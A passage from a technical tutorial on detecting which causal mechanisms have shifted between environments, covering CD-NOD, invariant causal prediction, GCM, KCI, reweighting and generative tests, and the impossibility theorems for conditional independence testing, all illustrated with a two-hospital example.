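For hospitals 0 and 1, step 2 removes the edge between E and X because they are independent with nothing held fixed, and the edge between E and Y because they are independent given M. The edge from E to M stays because M differs between the hospitals whatever the analyst holds fixed, so M is the only shifted variable. Step 3 removes the edge between X and Y. In step 4, the edge between X and M must point to M because X is independent of E without conditioning on M. The edge between M and Y points to Y because Y is independent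 of E only given M. Data from both hospitals together identify the whole graph, but data from either one alone do not.

Step 4 cannot direct the edge between X and M if both have shifted, as they have once hospital 2 joins the data. CD-NOD then assumes that the mechanisms of a cause and its effect change independently. Suppose that average severity a and instrument error b vary independently across many hospitals. In the true direction, from X to M, the changing quantities are a and b. In the wrong direction, the changing quantities are the mean of M, which is a + b, and the intercept when predicting X from M, which is (a − b)/2. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of a and b, so the wrong direction usually shows a dependence that the true direction lacks. CD-NOD chooses the direction with less dependence. If a and b are normal with equal variances, however, a +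 b and a − b are also independent, and CD-NOD cannot tell the two directions apart. Huang and colleagues assume that such coincidences do not occur.

They also assume that any hidden common cause is a function of the environment E, which may be a hospital or a point in time. The cause therefore takes one value throughout an environment. An economic policy that affects stock prices might meet this assumption, but a hidden trait that varies among patients in the same hospital would not.

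CD-NOD relies more on faithfulness than a test with known parents does. When the doctors in hospital 1 correct for the faulty instrument, the dose Y is unconditionally independent of E. CD-NOD therefore removes the edge between E and Y, misses the change in prescribing, and then wrongly orients the edge between the reading and the dose as running from the dose to the reading.

Mooij and colleagues offer a more general recipe, Joint Causal Inference. It describes each environment with one or more context variables (for hospitals, say, the make of instrument and the type of ward), pools the data, and hands everything to an existing algorithm for learning causal graphs. If that algorithm can cope with hidden common causes or feedback loops, so can the recipe. The analyst can tell the algorithm up to three things about the context variables:

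- None of the other variables causes them. This fails if ambulances take the sickest patients to hospital 1, because severity then helps determine the label.
- They share no hidden common cause with the other variables, as in a properly randomised trial.
- They are all related to one another through hidden causes. This saves the algorithm from having to work out arrows among them, which are rarely of interest.

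All three assumptions are optional, and Mooij and colleagues find the second the hardest to justify. In their example, a coin toss decides whether each plant gets sugar water or nothing. If the researcher records only the sugar, she will conclude that sugar makes plants grow, although the water may be the cause. The protein data raise a similar problem. The experimenters divided the cells into batches at random and added a different chemical to each, so the batch number satisfies the assumption. But the batches may also have been handled by different people or at different times of day. An arrow from E shows that something about the environment altered a mechanism, but identifying what it was requires other knowledge.

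An analyst who cares about only one variable does not need the whole graph. Invariant causal prediction, which Ni reviews, looks for the parents of a variable whose own mechanism has not shifted. It tests whether that variable is independent of E given each possible conditioning set, and returns the variables that belong to every set that passes. For the dose, the sets {M} and {X, M} pass, so the method correctly returns M. With valid tests at a threshold of 0.05, it includes a variable that is not a parent at most 5 per cent of the time. It may return nothing if the environments differ too little to rule out many sets. An analyst cannot use it on every variable in turn, because that would assume that no mechanism has shifted.

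### Hidden common causes

Even with a known graph and a perfect test, an analyst can get the wrong list of shifted variables if a hidden variable affects two recorded ones. Suppose nobody recorded severity X, and the doctors respond to it directly as well as to the reading M, so the dose Y equals M + X plus noise. As before, only the instrument in hospital 1 is faulty. Among patients with the same reading, those in hospital 1 are less ill on average, so the mean dose given M is 3M/2 in hospital 0 and (3M − 1)/2 in hospital 1. The analyst therefore flags Y, although the doctors in both hospitals choose doses in the same way.

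No amount of data on M and Y would reveal her error. The same figures would arise if severity played no part in prescribing and the doctors in hospital 1 gave half a unit less at every reading. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, although only M has shifted in one of them and both M and Y have shifted in the other.

Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, show that some data do decide between the two explanations. Their subject is root cause analysis, which compares a system's normal records with its records during a failure to find what broke. Once the analyst knows that M shifted, the remaining question is whether E affects Y only through M. In economics and statistics, a variable that meets this condition, and is unrelated to the hidden common causes, is called a valid instrument for the effect of M on Y. If M and Y each take two values, 0 and 1,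 a valid instrument must satisfy the following inequality for every m and y:

$$P(M=m,\,Y=y\mid E=0)+P(M=m,\,Y=1-y\mid E=1)\ \le\ 1$$

To see why, suppose 1 stands for a high reading or a high dose. If the hospital affects the dose only through the reading, then each patient with a high reading would get the same dose in either hospital. No patient would get both a high dose and a low one, so the shares of patients in these two groups cannot add up to more than 1. If 80 per cent of patients in hospital 0 have a high reading and a high dose, and 70 per cent in hospital 1 have a high reading and a low dose, the sum is 1.5, so the doctors' habits must differ between the hospitals. A sum of 1 or less is consistent with both explanations.

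Such inequalities are hard to derive for larger graphs, so Rahman and colleagues fit neural networks to all the mechanisms at once, including the hidden causes. Their method, RCA-DCM, keeps one variable's mechanism the same in both datasets and lets all the others change. If no such model can reproduce both datasets, that variable must have shifted. Otherwise, several lists of shifted variables may explain the data, since adding a variable to a list that explains it gives another that does. For the hospitals, the method should return M alone, which is correct, but only because it chooses the list with the fewest changes.

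In simulations with hidden common causes, RCA-DCM found exactly the right list of shifted variables in about 80 per cent of cases. On two online-shopping test applications, it ranked the true cause first in 88.0 and 77.6 per cent of cases, against 75.2 and 71.2 per cent for the best competitor. These results depend on at least partial knowledge of the graph, including where the hidden causes act. The method also assumes that the hidden causes have the same distribution in both datasets, so it would not suit a comparison of two hospitals whose patients differed in unrecorded severity of illness. Because no network fits a finite sample exactly, the analyst also has to decide how poor a fit counts as impossible.

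### Samples that leave some patients out

Selection bias arises when a patient's own values affect whether she appears in the data. Suppose both hospitals have accurate instruments and identical patients and doctors, but hospital 1 keeps records only for patients whose dose is above zero. The average recorded severity is then 0 in hospital 0 and 0.46 in hospital 1. Among recorded patients with severity X = 0, the average reading is 0 in hospital 0 and 0.56 in hospital 1. Among those with reading M = 0, the average dose is 0 in hospital 0 and 0.80 in hospital 1. Tests that condition each variable on its parents therefore flag all three variables, although the hospitals differ only in which records they keep.

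Hidden causes and selection leave different patterns, according to Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*. When a hidden cause changes between environments, the variables it directly affects appear to shift together. When the rule for selecting the sample changes, everything upstream of the selection appears to shift together, as X, M and Y did above. Their algorithm, STRUBI, tests every variable given its recorded parents in every pair of environments, using KCI where there are parents. It then looks for groups of variables that tend to shift in the same pairs. For each group A it calculates

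$$\text{coverage}(A)=\frac{\text{number of variables in } A}{\text{number of variables in } A \text{ or upstream of it}}$$

Selection should give a coverage of 1, and a hidden cause usually gives less. STRUBI attributes a group to selection if its coverage is at least 0.6.

The method needs the causal graph of the recorded variables, although in simulations it worked about as well with graphs learned from data. It also needs several environments, because two hospitals provide only one pair to compare, which can't show whether variables tend to shift together. Most importantly, it assumes that real shifts are sparse and independent of one another. If a hospital group replaces its instruments and retrains its doctors at the same time, M and Y will shift together even without a hidden variable.

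STRUBI clearly outperformed five other methods on simulated data, but the coverage rule is unreliable in small graphs. If a hidden cause affects M and Y in the chain X → M → Y, the coverage is 2/3, and STRUBI would wrongly infer selection. The theory behind the rule concerns large random graphs, in which a hidden cause is unlikely to affect a set of variables along with nearly everything upstream of them.

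### Changed arrows

A list of shifted variables does not identify which of a variable's parents now affects it differently. Bystrova and Devijver (2026), in *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting*, look for these changed effects directly. A difference graph contains an arrow only if the direct effect it represents differs between two environments. Two variables without an arrow between them may still be strongly related, as long as the relationship is the same in both environments.

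The correlation between two variables can change even when the effect of one on the other does not. Suppose Y equals X + bZ plus noise, where X, Z and the noise are independent with variance 1. If b goes from 1 to 2, the correlation between X and Y falls from 0.58 to 0.41, although the effect of X on Y is the same. Mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, changes too. The coefficient from a regression of Y on X stays at 1, so Bystrova and Devijver test whether regression coefficients are equal across environments.

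The variables to hold fixed in these regressions again depend on the graph. Suppose X affects Z and Z affects Y, but in one environment Y no longer responds to Z. Only the arrow from Z to Y belongs in the difference graph. But the coefficient from regressing Y on X alone also differs, because it is zero only in that environment. Holding Z fixed makes the coefficient on X zero in both environments. Bystrova and Devijver derive a rule for which conditioning sets remove such indirect differences, and their algorithm, LDIFFPC, searches for these sets without needing the graph.

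The method requires linear relationships, no hidden common causes, and exactly two environments, with no arrow reversing between them. It also tests less than the whole mechanism, because the difference graph shows only changes in slopes. If hospital 1's instrument doubles the contribution of severity, the difference graph contains X → M. The original fault leaves every slope unchanged, so the difference graph for the two hospitals is empty.

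## How the test statistics are computed

A conditional independence test compares patients from different hospitals who have the same values of the conditioning variables. If these variables take only a few values, many patients match exactly and the comparison is easy. If they are continuous, no two patients match exactly, and the analyst has to use regression, reweighting or artificial data instead.

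### Shuffling labels within cells

Suppose the two hospitals record severity X only as mild or severe, and the analyst wants to know whether the laboratory reading M depends on the hospital given X. She sorts the patients into two cells by severity. Within each cell she calculates how much higher the average reading is in hospital 1 than in hospital 2, and adds the two differences to get her test statistic. She then recalculates the statistic for every possible rearrangement of the hospital labels among the patients within each cell. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

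With three patients from each hospital in each of the two cells, there are 20 ways to arrange the hospital labels within a cell and 400 ways overall. If hospital 1's readings are all higher than hospital 0's in both cells, only the real arrangement gives the largest possible statistic, so the p-value is 1/400, or 0.0025. Larger samples have too many arrangements to list, but a random selection is enough.

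This test is exactly valid. If M's mechanism is the same in both hospitals, the labels in a cell carry no information about the readings, so every arrangement of the labels is equally likely. The real arrangement's statistic then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ranking among the top 5 per cent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove this for any test statistic, any sample size and any distribution of the data. The analyst shuffles labels only within cells, because moving them between cells would make a hospital with sicker patients appear to have a faulty instrument.

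The proof also covers continuous severity, but the test then has no power. Each patient is alone in a cell, so the real arrangement is the only possible one and the p-value is always 1. Grouping severity into broad cells restores the power but loses the guarantee. For example, hospital 2 has an accurate instrument and patients who are two units sicker on average. Among patients with severity above zero, the average severity is 0.80 in hospital 0 and 2.06 in hospital 2, so the average readings in that cell differ by 1.26 even though the mechanism is the same. Narrower cells reduce this difference but contain fewer patients, and the number of cells multiplies when there are several parents.

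### The generalised covariance measure

With continuous parents, the analyst can use regression to remove what the parents explain, and check whether the remainder is related to the hospital. The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, introduced, does this as follows for M given X:

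1. Pool the patients and fit a regression that predicts the reading from severity. Call the prediction $\hat f(x)$.
2. Estimate the probability that a patient with severity x comes from hospital 1, for example by logistic regression. Call it $\hat g(x)$.
3. For each patient i, with reading $m_i$ and label $e_i$, multiply the two residuals to get $R_i$.
4. Divide the average of these products by its standard error to get the test statistic T.

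In symbols, with $\bar R$ for the average product and n for the number of patients,

$$R_i=\big(m_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)\big(e_i-\hat g(x_i)\big),\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i R_i^2-\bar R^2}}$$

If nothing has shifted and the regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal in large samples. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable is further from zero than T, so the analyst rejects at the 0.05 level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. She can use any regression method, including random forests and neural networks.

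Suppose half the patients come from each hospital. Severity does not help to predict the hospital, so $\hat g(x)$ should be 1/2 for everyone, and the label's residual is 1/2 in hospital 1 and −1/2 in hospital 0. The average reading at severity x across both hospitals is x + 1/2, so the reading's residual is 1/2 plus noise in hospital 1 and −1/2 plus noise in hospital 0. In both hospitals the product of the two residuals averages 1/4, with a standard deviation of 1/2, so T should be about $\sqrt n/2$. With ten patients from each hospital this is 2.24, for a p-value of 0.025. An analyst who already knew how M depends on X got the same answer earlier by comparing averages of M − X, so GCM does almost as well as that comparison if its regressions are good.

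The denominator of T is the standard deviation of the products. Tests of partial correlation usually multiply the standard deviations of the two residuals instead. Shah and Peters show that this gives the wrong false positive rate when both residuals vary more at the same values of the conditioning variable.

### Why one bad regression does no harm

Write the reading's residual as true noise ε plus an error a in the first regression, and the label's residual as true noise ξ plus an error b in the second. Their product has four terms:

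$$(\varepsilon+a)(\xi+b)=\varepsilon\xi+a\xi+b\varepsilon+ab$$

If nothing has shifted, εξ averages zero. So does aξ, because a depends on severity and ξ averages zero at every level of severity. The term bε averages zero for the same reason. Only ab can bias the average, and it is zero if either regression is perfect.

The dose Y given the reading M shows this in numbers. Y has not shifted, but M is higher on average in hospital 1, so a patient's reading contains information about where she was treated. The true probability that she comes from hospital 1 is

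$$g(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2m-1)/4}}$$

Suppose the analyst's first regression ignores M and predicts the overall average dose of 0.5 for everyone. If she gets g right, the products still average zero. If her second regression also ignores M and predicts 1/2 for everyone, the products average 1/4, the same as for the faulty instrument, and with enough patients she will flag Y.

In practice both regressions contain errors. Shah and Peters require the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 patients, it is enough for the typical error in each regression to be well below 0.1. If the error in a single regression could bias the average, it would have to be well below 0.01. (The argument about aξ and bε is simplest if the analyst fits the regressions on separate data, but Shah and Peters usually recommend using the same data for everything, because the predictions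 are then more accurate at the points that matter.)

With more than two environments, the analyst can give each one its own 0-or-1 label and compute T for each label. She then compares the largest absolute value of T with the largest of a set of simulated normal variables that have the same correlations as the products.

### Shifts that cancel out

With two hospitals, GCM's average product estimates

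$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,(1-g(X))\,\Delta(X)\big]$$

where Δ(x) is the difference between the hospitals' mean readings at severity x. Patients whose severity is common in both hospitals count most, because g(1 − g) is largest when g is 1/2. The formula also shows which shifts GCM cannot detect. If the instrument in hospital 1 becomes noisier but stays right on average, Δ is zero everywhere. If it doubles the contribution of severity, so that M equals 2X plus noise, Δ(x) equals x. This is positive for sicker patients and negative for healthier ones, and averages zero. GCM will reject in only about 5 per cent of studies, however many patients there are.

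Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021), in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, prevent the cancellation by multiplying each product $R_i$ by a weight $w(x_i)$ that depends only on the conditioning set. If nothing has shifted, the weighted products still average zero. For the doubled contribution, a weight of 1 when severity is above zero and −1 when it is below raises the average from zero to 0.20. With 100 patients, $T$ should then be about 3.8.

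The analyst does not usually know the best weights. One version of the test tries several fixed weight functions and combines the results. The other uses part of the data to predict the sign of the product of residuals at each value of the conditioning set, then uses that predicted sign as the weight for the remaining data. Both versions lose some power when plain GCM already works well. In simulations with 200 data points, Scheidegger and colleagues varied a relationship from linear to quadratic. Plain GCM did best near the linear end. At the quadratic end it rejected no more often than expected by chance, while the weighted tests still had considerable power.

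Weighting does not help with the noisier instrument, because the difference in means is zero at every severity and stays zero under any weight. If M takes only two values, such as normal and abnormal, its mean determines its distribution, so the version with learned weights detects any shift given enough data. For a continuous M, the analyst can add transformed variables such as M², provided she chooses them before looking at the data. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, the mean of M² at each severity rises by 3, which GCM can detect.

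### The kernel conditional independence test

The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) does not require choosing weights and transformations one by one. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) introduced KCI before GCM existed, but GCM is a good starting point for explaining it.

The square of GCM's average product is almost the same as the average of $R_iR_j$ over all pairs of different patients. For the doubled contribution of severity, $R_i$ tends to be positive for sicker patients and negative for healthier ones. Pairs of similar patients therefore tend to have a positive $R_iR_j$, but pairs of a sick and a healthy patient cancel them. The remedy is to count similar pairs more. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two values are, and the most common is the Gaussian kernel

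$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

The kernel $k(x_i,x_j)$ equals 1 when $x_i$ and $x_j$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with the width ℓ setting how quickly it falls. With ℓ = 1, the expected average of $R_iR_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$ is 0.012, compared with 0 for $R_iR_j$ alone.

This version still compares only mean readings. To detect other changes, KCI also replaces the reading with a long list of its features, φ(m), which might include m, m² and so on. For a Gaussian kernel the list is infinite, but the computer never has to write it down, because the kernel gives the inner product of any two such lists directly. KCI regresses the features on severity and keeps the residuals. The product of two patients' reading residuals becomes

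$$\tilde K^M_{ij}=\big\langle \phi(m_i)-\hat\mu(x_i),\ \phi(m_j)-\hat\mu(x_j)\big\rangle$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted list of features for a patient with severity x. The label gets the same treatment, which gives $\tilde K^E_{ij}$. The full statistic, as He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, write it, is

$$\mathrm{KCI}_n=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)\;\tilde K^M_{ij}\;\tilde K^E_{ij}$$

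With Gaussian kernels and perfect regressions, the expected value of the KCI statistic is zero exactly when M is independent of the hospital given X. KCI can therefore also detect the noisier instrument, given enough data.

The usual regression method is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a patient's features from those of patients with similar severity. In matrix form, if $\mathbf K_X$ and $\mathbf K_M$ contain the kernel values for every pair of patients, the residual version of $\mathbf K_M$ is

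$$\tilde{\mathbf K}_M=\mathbf R\,\mathbf K_M\,\mathbf R,\qquad \mathbf R=\lambda(\mathbf K_X+\lambda\mathbf I)^{-1}$$

where λ controls how smooth the predictions are. For two hospitals, the kernel on the label hardly matters. A Gaussian kernel takes only two values there, one for patients from the same hospital and one for patients from different hospitals. Once the analyst subtracts the predictions, it is just a multiple of the ordinary product of label residuals.

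He et al. show that GCM is nearly a special case of KCI. If the features of the reading and the label are the numbers themselves, and k(x, x′) is always 1, KCI estimates the square of the quantity that GCM estimates. If k(x, x′) equals w(x)w(x′), KCI estimates the square of the quantity that weighted GCM estimates. With learned signs as weights, this kernel is 1 for two patients with the same predicted sign and −1 otherwise. The tests still differ because GCM divides by a standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, while KCI needs a different threshold.

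That threshold comes from the distribution of n times the statistic when nothing has shifted. In large samples, this is the distribution of a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables (shifted to have mean zero in the version above), with weights that depend on the kernels and the data. The analyst can estimate the weights and simulate the sum, or fit a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. In the wild bootstrap, she instead gives each patient a random sign, multiplies every term of the statistic's sum by the signs of its two patients, and recalculates the statistic many times. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the original statistic. All three methods assume that the regression errors are negligible, which is often untrue in practice. Zhang and colleagues stated that the large-sample result holds with estimated regressions, but He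 and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The analyst can leave out one of the regressions. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) discusses a variant called CIRCE, which subtracts predictions from only one of the two tested variables. She could, for example, estimate each patient's probability of coming from hospital 1 and use the raw readings. The expected value is still zero when nothing has shifted, but the statistic is no longer protected against errors in the remaining regression. Pogodin and colleagues find that even a rough second regression helps prevent false positives.

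KCI is slow on large samples because its matrices have a row and a column for every patient. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes two faster approximations, RCIT and RCoT, which replace the infinite list of features with a random selection.

### Reweighting one hospital to match the other

Another approach is to treat the hospitals as two separate samples and compare their conditional distributions directly. For Y given M, the difficulty is that the readings themselves are higher in hospital 1, so the pairs (M, Y) have different distributions even though the doctors behave in the same way. Lee and colleagues remove this difference with the density ratio

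$$r(m)=\frac{\text{density of } M \text{ at } m \text{ in hospital 1}}{\text{density of } M \text{ at } m \text{ in hospital 0}}$$

Weighting each patient in hospital 0 by r(m) gives the readings there the same distribution as in hospital 1. The weighted pairs (M, Y) then have the same distribution as hospital 1's pairs exactly when the distribution of Y given M is the same in both hospitals. In the example, r(m) equals $e^{(2m-1)/4}$, so a patient with a reading of 2.5 has a weight of 2.7 and one with a reading of −1.5 has a weight of 0.37. The weighted average dose in hospital 0 is 1, as in hospital 1. With equal numbers of patients in the two hospitals, r equals g/(1 − g), so the logistic regression from GCM's second step also provides the weights.

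After reweighting, the analyst can use any test that compares two ordinary samples. Lee and colleagues develop two.

The first test trains a classifier to tell which hospital a patient came from. If nothing has shifted, no classifier can have a weighted accuracy above 50 per cent on new patients, except by chance. For the faulty instrument, the best rule assigns a patient to hospital 1 if M − X is above 1/2, and is right 69 per cent of the time. The test statistic is the weighted accuracy minus 50 per cent, divided by its standard error. The analyst rejects the hypothesis of no shift if the statistic is above 1.64.

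This test needs separate data for training the classifier, estimating the weights and measuring the accuracy. Suppose each of two hospitals has 100 patients, and half are used to train the classifier. If 80 per cent of the rest are used to estimate the weights, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, only ten patients per hospital remain for the test. Even with the best classifier, the statistic would be about 1.9. Rotating the patients not used for training between estimating the weights and measuring the accuracy would raise it to about 4.1. GCM's T for the same 200 patients would be about 7.1.

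The second test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how alike patients are within and between hospitals. If v stands for a patient's reading and dose together, and v′ for those of another patient, the squared MMD is

$$\mathbb{E}_{1,1}\big[k(v,v')\big]+\mathbb{E}_{0,0}\big[r(m)\,r(m')\,k(v,v')\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{1,0}\big[r(m')\,k(v,v')\big]$$

where the subscripts give the hospitals of v and v′. With a Gaussian kernel this is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The analyst can compute it in many small blocks of patients, which gives an approximately normal average, or on all the test patients at once, which usually has more power but needs a bootstrap for the threshold.

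Both tests depend on how much the hospitals' covariate distributions overlap. Lee and colleagues simulated a shift of 0.5 in the mean outcome given ten covariates, with 2,000 data points. In one setting, the means of four covariates differed by one standard deviation between the two groups. The average squared weight is then about 55, so by a common rule of thumb, a weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample one fifty-fifth its size. In the other setting, all the covariates lay between −0.5 and 0.5 in both groups, so no weight could be very large.

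| Test | Shifts detected, large differences in covariates | Shifts detected, covariates restricted |
|---|---|---|
| GCM | 70% | 93% |
| RCIT | 61% | 96% |
| Reweighting with a classifier | 9% | 99% |
| Reweighting with MMD on all test patients | 9% | 100% |

No method did best throughout. GCM lost power in another simulation where the spread of the outcome changed, as expected of a test that compares means.

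If the parents have the same distribution in both hospitals, as severity does, the analyst does not need weights. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) gives a kernel test for this case. The test repeatedly splits the pooled patients into two random groups, keeping each patient's severity and reading together, to estimate how large the statistic gets by chance. The test would work for M given X but not for Y given M.

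### Generating outcomes for the other hospital's patients

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, avoid both density ratios and the need to find similar patients. For M given X, their test has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on each hospital's data that produces random readings for a given severity.
2. Use hospital 1's model to generate a reading for each patient in hospital 0, and hospital 0's model for each patient in hospital 1.
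3. Compare the real readings with the generated ones in each hospital.
4. Multiply the differences from the two hospitals and average the products.

If nothing has shifted, the real and generated readings for a patient have the same distribution. For the faulty instrument, the real readings average one unit lower than the generated ones in hospital 0 and one unit higher in hospital 1, so the products average −1.

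To detect changes other than in the mean, the test compares functions f and g of severity and reading, and searches for the pair that gives the largest result:

$$\hat U=\sup_{f,g}\ \Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i^0,m_i^0)-f(x_i^0,\hat m_i^0)\big]\big[g(x_i^1,m_i^1)-g(x_i^1,\hat m_i^1)\big]\Big|$$

The superscripts indicate the hospital, and a hat marks a generated reading. The test assumes n patients from each hospital and pairs them arbitrarily when the samples are independent. When the samples are related, for example if each pair is one patient treated in both hospitals, the test uses a third function. The functions come from a kernel and have a limited size, so the maximum is finite, although the search may not find it exactly. To get a p-value, the analyst draws a random normal number for each term, subtracts the average of these numbers from each one, multiplies the terms by the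 results, and repeats the search. The analyst then counts how often the new result is at least as large as the original.

Multiplying the two differences gives the same protection against model errors as in GCM. If one model's readings are 0.1 too high on average and the other's are accurate, the products still average zero when nothing has shifted. If both are 0.1 too high, the products average 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore only require each model's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. They train the models on different patients from those in the comparison, and rotate the groups so that every patient is used. The later paper *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) gives a related test that only requires the models' errors to shrink to zero, at any rate.

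Generative tests are most attractive when the outcome has several dimensions or the conditioning set is large, because density ratios are then hard to estimate and similar patients are hard to find. When the outcome is a single reading with one parent, two regressions are usually enough, and training two generative models is much more work.

### Fixed numbers of patients

GCM and KCI assume independent draws, and a study that recruits exactly 500 patients from each of two hospitals violates this assumption. If 1,000 patients were drawn independently from a population split equally between the hospitals, the number from hospital 1 would vary from study to study with a standard deviation of about 16. Fixing that number at 500 removes the variation and makes the hospital labels dependent, because any 999 of them determine the last one.

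Whether this matters depends on the statistic. Suppose the analyst skips the regression for the reading and averages $m_i(e_i-1/2)$, which is allowed in principle if severity is unrelated to the hospital, and that readings in both hospitals have mean 10 and variance 2. With random labels, each product has a standard deviation of about 5, mostly because one extra patient from hospital 1 adds about 5 to the total. If the number of patients from each hospital is fixed, this source of variation disappears, and the relevant standard deviation is only 0.7. A threshold based on random labels would be seven times too high, and she would miss most shifts. The mismatch could affect other statistics differently, and Lee and colleagues warn that it can invalidate a test.

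GCM largely avoids the problem because its residuals average zero, so adding or removing a few patients from one hospital hardly changes the sum. Lee and colleagues prove this when the true regressions are known, but estimated regressions may be more sensitive. For other CI tests, the analyst can use their repair from the first section, which slightly reduces the total number of patients, draws the number from hospital 1 from a binomial distribution, and discards the patients left over.

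Once shuffled, the remaining rows are distributed exactly like independent draws. With 500 patients per hospital and the settings from Lee and colleagues' experiments, the total to keep is 926. If the draw gives 470 patients from hospital 1, the analyst keeps 456 from hospital 0 and discards the other 74 patients. About 1.4 per cent of the time, the number drawn for one of the hospitals exceeds 500. The procedure then reports no shift without running the test, which slightly reduces power but cannot cause a false positive. The share of discarded patients shrinks as the sample grows.

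The within-cell shuffling, reweighting and generative tests do not need this repair, because their theory already allows for fixed numbers.

### What each test needs and can detect

The table below shows which of three instrument faults each test would detect with enough data. The faulty instrument either reads one unit too high, doubles the contribution of severity to the reading, or adds noise without changing the average.

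| Test | What it needs | One unit too high | Doubled severity | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within cells | Few distinct values of the parents, with patients from both hospitals in the same cells | Yes | Yes, if the statistic does not let differences between cells cancel | Yes, if the statistic compares spread |
| GCM | Two fairly accurate regressions | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted GCM | Two fairly accurate regressions, and weights that are fixed in advance or learned from spare data | Yes | Yes | No |
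| KCI with Gaussian kernels | Two accurate kernel regressions, and suitable kernel widths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reweighting with a classifier | An accurate density ratio, good overlap, and spare data for training | Yes | Yes, if the classifier is flexible | Yes, if the classifier is flexible |
| Reweighting with MMD | An accurate density ratio and good overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generated outcomes | Two accurate generative models and some overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |

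## Why unshifted variables get flagged

In the two-hospital example, doctors choose the dose Y the same way in both hospitals, so a test that holds the laboratory reading M exactly fixed finds no shift in Y. An analyst might instead hold M only roughly fixed, by comparing patients whose readings have the same sign.

| Patients compared | Mean dose in hospital 0 | Mean dose in hospital 1 | Difference |
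|---|---|---|---|
| Readings above zero | 1.13 | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Readings below zero | −1.13 | −0.83 | 0.30 |

Among patients with positive readings, those in hospital 1 have higher readings on average, so they get higher doses. Holding only the sign of M fixed still lets the rest of the shift in M affect Y. Collecting more data makes a false flag more likely. If the analyst compares mean doses among patients with positive readings, she wrongly flags Y in about 44 per cent of studies with 100 patients per hospital, and in 98 per cent of studies with 500.

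Narrower groups help a great deal. If each group is w units wide, the mean doses within a group differ by roughly w²/24, which is 0.04 for groups one unit wide and 0.0004 for groups a tenth of a unit wide. But the difference never reaches zero, and the test will detect it if the sample is large enough.

The other two variables do not have this problem. Illness severity X has no parents, so the test has nothing to hold fixed. M has X as a parent, but severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, so even crude groups contain comparable patients. An unshifted variable is at risk of being flagged when its parents' distributions differ between environments. These false alarms therefore tend to occur downstream of a real shift, among the variables that the test is supposed to identify as unshifted.

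### No test is valid for every distribution

Regression and reweighting also hold a continuous variable fixed only approximately. Shah and Peters proved that no cleverer method can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose the conditioning set S is continuous, and a test of whether V is independent of the environment label E given S has a false positive rate of at most α for every distribution where the independence holds. Then the test also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution Q where the independence fails:

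$$\sup_{P:\,V \perp\!\!\!\perp E\mid S}\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{reject})\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{reject})\le\alpha\ \text{ for every } Q$$

With α = 0.05, such a test detects a real shift at most 5 per cent of the time, however large the shift is, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time. The theorem holds for any sample size, even if all the variables have known bounds.

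Lee and colleagues proved the same result for studies that recruit a fixed number of patients from each hospital, a case that Shah and Peters's proof does not cover.

The proof hides information where no test will find it. It starts with the faulty instrument, where M really has shifted, and adds a second, imaginary pair of hospitals with the same readings. There, the digits of a patient's severity from the thirtieth decimal place onwards encode her laboratory reading, and both instruments copy those digits. The reading is then the same function of severity in both hospitals, so M has not shifted. Only the distribution of severity differs, in those unexamined digits.

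The real and imaginary datasets agree to 29 decimal places, so a test rejects about equally often on both. A rejection is correct for the real hospitals and a false positive for the imaginary ones. If the test's false positive rate never exceeds 5 per cent, its power to detect the faulty instrument cannot exceed 5 per cent either. (The thirtieth decimal place comes from an example by He and colleagues. The full proof hides the digits as far along as a given test requires, and adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous.)

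Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter proof that needs no hidden digits, although it requires the test to be valid for discrete distributions too. Suppose we draw a billion patients from the real hospitals and treat them as the whole population. No two of them have exactly the same severity, so severity determines both the reading and the hospital. The reading and the hospital are therefore independent given severity, and a valid test must reject at most 5 per cent of the time on samples from this population.

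However, a random sample of 1,000 patients from the list looks just like a sample from the real hospitals unless the same patient is drawn twice. With n patients and a list of length N, the chance of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2N), or about 0.0005 here. The test's power on the real hospitals is therefore at most 5.05 per cent, and a long enough list brings this limit as close to 5 per cent as desired.

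### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems show that any useful test needs assumptions, but they do not imply that a given test will fail on a particular dataset. They also do not apply if a variable has no parents, or if the conditioning variables take only a few values, in which case shuffling environment labels among samples with the same conditioning values gives an exactly valid test.

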